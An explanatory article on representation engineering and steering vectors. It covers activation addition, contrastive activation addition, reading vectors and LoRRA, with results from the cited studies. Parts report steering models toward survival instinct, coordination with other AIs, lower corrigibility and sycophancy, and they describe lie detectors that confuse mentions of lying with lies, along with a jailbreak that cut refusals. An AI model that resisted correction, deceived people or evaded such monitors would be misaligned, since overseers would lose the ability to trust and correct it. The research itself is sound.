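# Representation engineering and steering vectors as an alternative to circuit-based interpretability

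## What does it mean to study a language model from the top down?

Representation engineering is a family of methods for examining and altering the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. A researcher looks for a pattern across many of those numbers that goes with a concept such as honesty or anger. The researcher can then measure the pattern, or strengthen or weaken it to see how the output changes. The best-known tool for changing the pattern is the steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal state during a run, without having to retrain the model.

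*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the field under that name and contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from the bottom up by reverse-engineering its neurons and the connections between them. Representation engineering works top-down, starting with a high-level concept and studying the pattern of activity that goes with it, while leaving aside the lower-level machinery.

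### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the input into tokens, and the model converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in turn. The resulting numbers are called activations, and researchers use the same word for the whole list at a given layer and token. Activations change with the input, but the model's weights are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next.

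Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so a pronoun late in a sentence can receive information from a name near the start. A block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Most later work on steering assumes the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, both parts read from a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

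The additive design makes steering possible. When a researcher adds a vector halfway through the layers, it becomes part of the same sum as the layers' outputs, and the later layers process it along with the rest. Elhage and colleagues note that information, once added, stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it.

They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If you rotated the whole space and rotated the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect any single number in the stream, such as the 57th, to stand for anything by itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and a meaningful pattern may involve most of them.

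### Directions, with a worked example

A list of three numbers is a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of a thousand numbers is a point in thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a line through such a space. If activations from cheerful sentences lie towards one end of a line and those from gloomy sentences lie towards the other, a new activation's position along that line measures cheerfulness.

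In an imaginary model whose residual stream has only three numbers, the activation at some token is (1, 2, 2), and the direction for cheerfulness is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The direction uses both the second and third numbers, so neither alone is "the cheerfulness number". To read the concept, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. This operation, called the dot product, gives 0 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8.

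Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. With a steering coefficient of 3, the added vector is (0, 1.8, 2.4), the activation becomes (1, 3.8, 4.4), and the reading rises to 5.8. The rise is exactly 3 because the direction has length one. A coefficient of −3 would lower the reading to −0.2.

Removing the concept means subtracting as much of the direction as the activation contains, which is 2.8 times (0, 0.6, 0.8), or (0, 1.68, 2.24). This leaves (1, 0.32, −0.24), which has a reading of 0. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), gives the general formula for the new activation as R − (R·v / |v|²) v, where R is the original activation and v is the direction. Dividing by the squared length makes the formula work for directions that are not of length one.

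Addition changes every activation by the same vector, while removal subtracts an amount that depends on the activation. Both operations leave anything at right angles to the direction unchanged, so the first number in the example stays at 1. They also change the reading for any concept whose direction overlaps with this one. If formality lay along (0, 1, 0), adding cheerfulness would also have raised the formality reading from 2 to 3.8.

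The arithmetic works for any direction, including a random one, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given direction has anything to do with cheerfulness and whether the model uses it.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

The bottom-up programme developed in work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features, such as a detector for curves or for dog heads, are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights link features into circuits that carry out recognisable computations. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models. For curve detectors, they traced how the network builds these units from simpler line and curve detectors.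 They then set the weights by hand according to this explanation and got units that behaved much like the originals.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied circuit-based interpretability to a natural language task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

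To find the parts responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the signal along a single path with the signal from a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the right name then lost much of its lead, the path mattered. The search turned up a circuit of 26 attention heads, which carries out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name, John, has occurred twice.
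2. Others steer the attention of the last group away from the repeated name.
3. The last group, the "name mover" heads, copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with average values and measuring how well the model could still do the task. The circuit preserved most of the model's performance, but it failed the hardest of their tests for completeness. They also found backup heads that take over the copying only when the regular name movers are knocked out, and other heads that make the right answer less likely. They left the MLPs for later work. The task has nonetheless remained a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model, GPT-2 small, to study the prompts that the model gets wrong.

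Attention heads are convenient units to study because the architecture already defines them. Neurons have proved harder to use as units. Olah and colleagues had already found one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to studying circuits, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

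A leading explanation is superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network may need to represent more features than that. It can do so by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. On this view, the network does represent the features, but as directions that span many neurons rather than as individual neurons.

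Circuit researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to recover these hidden directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on activations from two small language models of the Pythia family. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network. It compares an activation with every direction in a learned dictionary, sets negative results to zero, and keeps the rest as coefficients. It then rebuilds the activation as the sum of the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training minimises

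(reconstruction error)² + α × (sum of the coefficients),

where the second term makes it costly to use many directions at once, and α sets how costly. The dictionary can be larger than the space it describes: at a ratio of two, an activation of 512 numbers gets 1,024 directions.

One of the resulting directions was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". Cunningham and colleagues also tried their dictionary on the indirect-object task. They edited the activations one direction at a time to make the model respond as though the sentence had contained a different name. This took fewer edits than with principal component analysis, a standard way of splitting data into its main axes of variation. In the early layers, the dictionary directions scored far higher on an automated measure of interpretability than directions from rival methods,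 but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

Sparse autoencoders and steering methods both look for directions. To build a steering vector, a researcher chooses a concept first and supplies examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled directions that researchers must interpret afterwards.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods lean on the idea that a model's concepts correspond to directions. In the informal version given by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, the linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts linearly, as directions in some representation space. Park and colleagues found at least three different things that "linearly" could mean:

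- *Subspace.* The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", the difference between "queen" and "king", and all similar differences lie along one line.
- *Measurement.* A linear formula applied to the activation gives the probability that the concept is present, on the logarithmic scale of odds. The dot product in the worked example is the core of such a formula.
- *Intervention.* Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were.

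A direction that is good for one purpose may not be good for the others. Park and colleagues give precise definitions under which the three are connected. They treat a concept as anything about the output that can vary on its own, such as whether a word is French or English, and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. They prove that if a concept has a direction in their sense, adding the matching vector makes that concept more probable and leaves the probabilities of causally separable concepts unchanged. The proofs apply to the vector at the end of the model, just before it scores the next token. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against extending the proofs to the intermediate layers, where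 most steering takes place.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that a network represents all of its features as linear directions, and the weak form holds that it represents some of them this way. A steering vector for sentiment requires only that the network represent sentiment as a linear direction. Lee and colleagues trace the current popularity of the phrase to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and co-workers. They counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

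### From word vectors to steering vectors

The idea that meaning might follow simple arithmetic is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of language model. The network had been trained only to predict words, but when they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", the result was very close to "queen". The same method correctly completed almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", while random guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time.

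Similar vector arithmetic works in image generators. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) applied it to the vectors from which a generator produces faces. The vector for a man with glasses, minus the vector for a man without glasses, plus the vector for a woman without glasses, produced a woman with glasses. Vectors from single images gave unstable results, but averaging three examples of each kind fixed this. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) used subtraction to obtain a "smiling" vector, then added it to the vectors for other faces with different multipliers. A larger multiplier produced a broader smile, and subtracting the vector removed the smile. The vector and multiplier play the same roles as a steering vector and steering coefficient in a language model.

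Language models that write fluent text came later, and the first steering vectors for them were laborious to make. In 2022, Subramani and co-workers kept a model's weights fixed and searched for a vector that would make it produce a chosen sentence, adjusting the vector slightly at each step. According to *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), these vectors reproduced their sentences almost perfectly, but each one required its own search. In 2023, Li and co-workers published inference-time intervention, which avoided this search. They trained simple classifiers to find attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations in the direction from the false average to the true average.

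Turner's group independently developed a similar method and first described it in blog posts about a maze-navigating agent and the language model GPT-2-XL. Three papers from the second half of 2023 then shaped the field as it is now. In August, Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which computes a steering vector from as little as one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In October, Zou and colleagues published a broader programme for both reading and controlling concepts. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs. Other papers often cite it under its first author's earlier name, Rimsky.

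## How are steering vectors made, and how reliably do they work?

### Activation addition

For activation addition, Turner and colleagues start from a contrast pair, two short prompts that differ in the property they want to change, such as "Love" and "Hate". They then proceed as follows:

1. They pad the shorter prompt on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. They run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
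3. They subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position, to get the steering vector.
4. They multiply the vector by the steering coefficient, which is typically below 15.
5. They run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled vector at a chosen position in the text, and let the remaining layers finish the run.

The subtraction should largely cancel whatever the two prompts have in common, such as being a single English word. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the "Love" vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

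Turner and colleagues hoped that steering could bring out behaviour that no prompt could. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model would assign low probability to eloquent mathematical prose whatever the prompt, because its training data contained none, but steering might activate both abilities at once. Their experiments dealt with the simpler properties of topic, sentiment and toxicity.

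To make a vector for the topic of weddings, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". They then tried the vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the sixth layer, which worked best, over 90% of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% of the unsteered ones. This is an easy test, since a text can mention weddings without making much sense. But the vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings, without making it worse on unrelated text.

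The toxicity results were more modest. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, steering lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from .134 to .112. The continuations also became less fluent, with disfluency rising from 8.9 to 13.8, and less relevant to their prompts. On the newer LLaMA-3, which was less toxic before steering, toxicity fell only from .114 to .108, with little loss of fluency.

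### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery and colleagues objected that activation addition works inconsistently across behaviours and is not robust to changes of prompt, and that Turner's group had tested it only on GPT-2-XL. The last objection no longer applies, since the later version of Turner's paper covers OPT and LLaMA-3. The other two are harder to answer with a single pair, because the resulting vector reflects every difference between the two prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues do, tends to cancel the accidental differences.

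Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers (A) yes and (B) no. It belongs to a dataset on corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or modify the model. The positive text ends in "A" and the negative text in "B", and everything before the letter is identical. The steering vector is the mean difference

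v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive letter) − a(question, negative letter)],

where N is the number of questions, the sum runs over all of them, and a is the residual stream at the answer letter in a chosen layer. When the model writes its answer, the researchers add a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt.

The two texts in a pair also differ in the letter, so the activations could reflect only "A" versus "B". To check, Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations along their main axes of variation. About a third of the way through the layers, the activations began to separate by behaviour as well as by letter. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10.

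They tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer matching the behaviour. In the last two columns, the model had a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Coefficient −1 | Unsteered | Coefficient +1 | System prompt only | System prompt and +1 |
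|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

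Corrigibility rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fell slightly, although the vector was meant to raise it. For five of the seven behaviours, using the vector with the system prompt had more effect than the prompt alone. For the other two, sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector made the behaviour less likely.

The sycophancy vector worked better on free text. When the researchers asked the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat about eating only dessert at every meal, it praised the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers for all seven behaviours, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for each one.

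Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with finetuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights. They finetuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions, and it learned to give the desired answers on held-out ones. Steering the finetuned models shifted three of the seven behaviours further in both directions. Finetuning for sycophancy did not carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text, while steering did. Steering made little difference to scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but larger coefficients degraded the text, so the researchers kept them small.

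### Inputs that move the wrong way

These results from 2023 are averages, which can rise even when many individual answers move the other way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual questions by applying contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they calculated the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other answer at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to the results and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the desired answer less likely, and nearly half of the questions in several datasets had one.

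The answer letters caused some of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the desired behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either one. Yet steering worked better in the corrigibility dataset when the desired answer was B, and in a dataset about the model's self-awareness when it was A. The words "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect in questions that used them as answers. The two biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Since the training data were already balanced, rebalancing them would not solve the problem.

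Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors had been made without those instructions. Vectors that had worked well before mostly still worked, but less well on average, particularly on Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

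In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that went online in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to make the vector. Each contrast pair gives a difference between its positive and negative activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average represents them well if they point in roughly the same direction, but may resemble few of them if they point in many directions. Braun measured this agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Across 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, higher agreement between the individual differences and their average was associated with more reliable steering, as was a wider gap between the positive and negative activations along the steering direction.

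*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, September 2026) confirms the link on newer models, using 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The correlation between Braun's measure of agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups, did slightly better overall. Both measures remained useful after the researchers controlled for dataset and layer, so they offer an easy way to check a vector before using it.

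The two studies suggest different reasons for the failures. Braun suspects that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, so no steering vector would represent them well. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations around a direction they chose and mixed in other features as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference recovered that direction. This suggests that a vector can fail because noise obscures a direction that does exist. But the artificial data always contained such a direction, so the result doesn't rule out Braun's explanation for real models. The evidence from real models is also correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

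### Side effects

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also damage the model's other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on that damage. Raj applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

Raj used separate questions to build each vector, to choose its settings and to test the result. Raj first chose the layer, based only on its effect on behaviour. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. When the allowed loss was one percentage point, a coefficient qualified only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for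 the loss was no more than one point on each benchmark. Among the qualifying coefficients, Raj took the one with the largest effect on behaviour. If none was both useful and within the limit, the coefficient stayed at zero, which means no steering. Raj then tested the settings on new questions and did not change any that failed.

Steering four models on seven behaviours, in two directions each, gave 56 cases. With an allowed loss of one point, 32 cases ended with a coefficient of zero, meaning no steering. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the allowed loss. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 nonzero cases (72.7%) passed both tests, and with five points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. Raising the limit from one point to three therefore made much more difference than raising it from three to five. Raj notes that the result at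 one point may partly reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real losses.

Steering had a modest but stable effect on behaviour. It moved the probability of the matching answer in the direction of steering by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made from pairs with shuffled labels or random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The change therefore depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model. Because these figures are averages, a setting could pass even if some individual answers moved the wrong way, as they did in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

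Steering that stayed within the limit on three benchmarks still worsened performance on other tests. With the settings for a three-point loss, accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what comes next, rose by 6.63%, and stronger steering raised it more.

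Steering gave mixed results on free-text answers. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without being told which were steered. The sycophancy score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The refusal score fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering, but it also fell, to 2.51, with positive steering. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Sycophancy had been the weakest behaviour in Panickssery's multiple-choice test of the 13B model, so multiple-choice results are a poor guide to free text and can either understate or overstate the effect of steering.

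Other ways of computing the vector do not remove the trade-off. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning as baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how clearly the answers expressed a target concept and how much the models lost in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other areas. Increasing the strength generally increased both the effect and the side effects. Some steering methods made the answers express the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model did, but all of those methods had greater side effects overall. Training the vector tended to give a better balance between effect and side effects than computing it directly, as contrastive activation addition does. Steering has the advantage over prompting that its strength can be adjusted.

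### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A steering vector can also be built into a model's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats the same reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra could not use gradients, the basis of ordinary training. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a sign that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

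Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that Astra had read weights directly only in experiments on far smaller networks. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model up to 50 times on batches of practice problems.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that resembles the recipes from 2023. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged Qwen's residual stream over the looping texts and the productive texts separately, subtracted the productive average from the looping average, and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction u for looping.

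Astra then edited the weights through which the MLPs in two layers write to the residual stream. These weights form a matrix, and each of its columns is a vector that the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the activity of one neuron. Astra replaced a column w with

w − α(u·w)u.

With α = 1, this formula removes a concept from a column of weights in the same way as from an activation. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each layer, which reverses each column's component along u and makes it five times as large. In Astra's own trials, removing the looping direction from every column in both layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, and the final edit reached 55%. Using a random direction gave 12.5%.

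Every change to a column is a multiple of u, so the edited MLP adds some extra amount of u to the residual stream at each token. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore describe the edit as a special case of activation steering. The direction is fixed, but unlike with an ordinary steering vector, the strength depends on the current activations. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the edited neurons write 40–56% more along u when the model is looping than when it goes on to finish its answer, so the edit steers more strongly when correction is needed.

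Much of the improvement recovers an ability Qwen already had. Syed found that the unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 when its extended reasoning, the part that loops, is off. With extended reasoning on, the model with Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's test and used an average of almost 22,000 tokens per answer.

Wang and colleagues improved the edit by training a second vector to set how strongly it pushes along u at each token. They also found that Astra's short, artificial texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own output. The gap was smaller in Barry's version of the edit, which chose the columns differently. That version scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one computed from Qwen's own reasoning.

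## How does representation engineering read and change concepts inside a model?

Turner's and Panickssery's groups built vectors mainly to change what a model writes. Zou and colleagues first looked for a direction that tracks a concept and checked how well it did so, and only then used it to alter the model. Most of their experiments used the Llama 2 Chat models, and the concepts included truthfulness, morality, probability and emotion.

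### Linear artificial tomography

They named their reading method linear artificial tomography, or LAT, by analogy with the brain scans that neuroscientists take while a person performs a task. It has three steps:

1. *Design the stimuli and the task.* The stimuli are short texts that vary in the concept. Each one goes into a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following" and ends "The amount of truthfulness is". The template matters: in a test on the concept of utility, accuracy fell sharply when the model received the texts alone.
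2. *Collect activations.* The researchers run the model on each filled-in template and record its activations, by default at the last token, just before the model would state the amount.
3. *Fit a linear model.* They pair up the texts, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length one. Principal component analysis then finds the axis along which these differences vary most. This first principal component is the reading vector.

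To measure the concept in a new text, researchers put the text in the same template and take the dot product of its activation with the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to find this vector.

Contrastive activation addition can average its differences because someone has marked which text in each pair is the positive one. LAT can pair unlabeled texts at random. In the imaginary three-number model, some differences might be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and an equal number (0, −0.6, −0.8), because the more cheerful text comes first in some pairs and second in others. The average is zero, but all the differences lie on one axis, which principal component analysis finds. Determining which direction along that axis means "more cheerful" requires at least a few labels.

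The template above is for concepts, which Bartoszcze and colleagues describe as static properties. Functions, which are processes the model carries out, such as lying or seeking power, need a different template. For honesty, the researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and they put the same statement after both instructions. They record the activations at every token of the statement because the model has to perform the function each time it produces a token. For morality and power, vectors from the concept template were useful for tracking how the model judged a situation, while vectors from the function template were better at tracking its inclination to act.

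### Truthfulness and honesty

A truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, while an honest model asserts what it believes, which can be mistaken. A false answer may therefore come from ignorance or dishonesty, and a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong does not distinguish between the two.

Zou and colleagues tried to separate the two with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored it in three ways. Standard scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. A prompt-based heuristic has the model rate the truthfulness of each option on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". LAT uses the reading vector for truthfulness, which the researchers built from three different sets of stimuli: 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge, five examples written by Llama 2 13B Chat,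 and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Scoring | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Heuristic | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

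Every reading vector was much more accurate than standard scoring. The heuristic is a fairer comparison because it also prompts the model about truthfulness, while standard scoring does not. LAT beat the heuristic by 23 to 27 points on the smallest model and by 7 to 11 on the largest. On the 13B model, two vectors beat it by 3 to 4 points, but the vector from ARC questions scored slightly below it. That vector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 runs, so the small deficit means little.

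The researchers call the procedure unsupervised because the principal component analysis uses no labels. However, they used a few labeled examples to choose the layer and sign of each vector: 25 for the ARC vector, five for the model-written one, and the six sample questions themselves for the third.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are low largely because the models are dishonest, knowingly giving answers that depart from their internal concept of truth. The results support only the weaker claim that, when the model is given a template about truthfulness, its activations contain information about the right answer that standard scoring misses. Dishonesty would require that information to be present when the model answers normally, which this comparison does not test.

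The token at which researchers take the reading also affects its accuracy. In another test, the user's message included a randomly chosen guess about how truthful the answer was. On the 13B model, this lowered the heuristic's accuracy from 50.3% to 39.5%, and LAT's accuracy at the last token from 49.7% to 37.8%, so a reading taken just before the model answers can be almost as easy to sway as the answer. LAT's accuracy stayed at 50.6% when the reading was taken at the middle token of the word "truthfulness" in the template.

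On five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, LAT also did better than few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over ten runs with different examples, the gain ranged from 0.8 points on CommonsenseQA to 10.8 on both OpenbookQA and RACE. The researchers warn that a small fraction of runs may do much worse. An activation has thousands of numbers, and a handful of examples may happen to differ in some superficial feature, which the first principal component can then pick up instead of correctness.

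### Detectors for lying and immorality

The reading vector for honesty distinguished held-out examples with the honest instruction from those with the dishonest one over 90% of the time. The researchers turned it into a lie detector by adding up the readings from the middle 20 layers at each token and reversing the sign.

In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. When the teacher asks for the grade, the model says it was a D−. When the prompt adds that the student must not get a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the detector responds more strongly. But the detector also responds to the words "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where the model mentions the temptation to lie and rejects it. The detector therefore responds to mentions of lying as well as to lies.

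A detector for immorality had a similar fault. It responded when a model considered threatening children with a firearm, but also when harmless text contained the words "use the gun". Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the detector may not reliably track intent.

Reading worked better for harmful requests. The researchers made a vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to Vicuna-13B, another chat model. The vector distinguished the two kinds with over 90% accuracy, even when the instructions included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. One jailbreak, a nonsensical string of characters, reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to 16%, even though those requests could still be identified as harmful from the model's activations.

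### From reading to control

A reading vector can also serve as a steering vector, but it pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues expected this to limit its effect, so they proposed two alternatives that depend on the input.

Researchers compute a new contrast vector for each input. They run the model on the input once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then add the difference between the two sets of activations during an ordinary run. Editing an early layer changes what later layers compute, which makes vectors calculated in advance less effective. When editing several layers, researchers therefore start with the earliest and recalculate the contrast before editing the next. The extra runs more than triple the computation needed for an answer.

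Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, moves this cost into a short training stage. Ordinary finetuning trains a model to produce particular outputs, whereas LoRRA trains it to produce particular activations. For each training example, it minimises the distance

‖r′ − (r + αv)‖,

where r is the original model's activation, v is the contrast vector for that example, α is the strength, and r′ is the activation of the model in training. The original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only small added matrices, each the product of two thin ones, which is what "low-rank" refers to. After 40 to 80 training steps, the researchers can merge these matrices into the weights, and the model then runs at its normal speed.

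They tested all three methods, along with a variant of activation addition, on TruthfulQA with standard scoring. They made the reading vectors and trained LoRRA with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset to avoid using the test questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Llama 2 Chat | No control | Activation addition (variant) | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
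| 7B | 31.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

Prompting the models to be more truthful did not help. The two fixed vectors helped a little, LoRRA helped more, and the contrast vector helped most, bringing the 13B model's answers to about the accuracy that LAT had reached by reading its activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) also adapts to the input. It learns an intervention that changes with the context, arguing that no single vector can suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input.

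Researchers must also decide how to apply a vector. They can add or subtract it, or project it out, which removes the activation's component along it as in the worked example. Zou and colleagues also used a conditional operation,

R′ = R + sign(R·v) v,

which adds v when the reading R·v is positive and subtracts it when the reading is negative. An activation that already leans towards "harmful" moves further that way, and one that leans towards "harmless" moves further the other way. Adding a harmfulness vector every time would instead push the model towards refusing everything.

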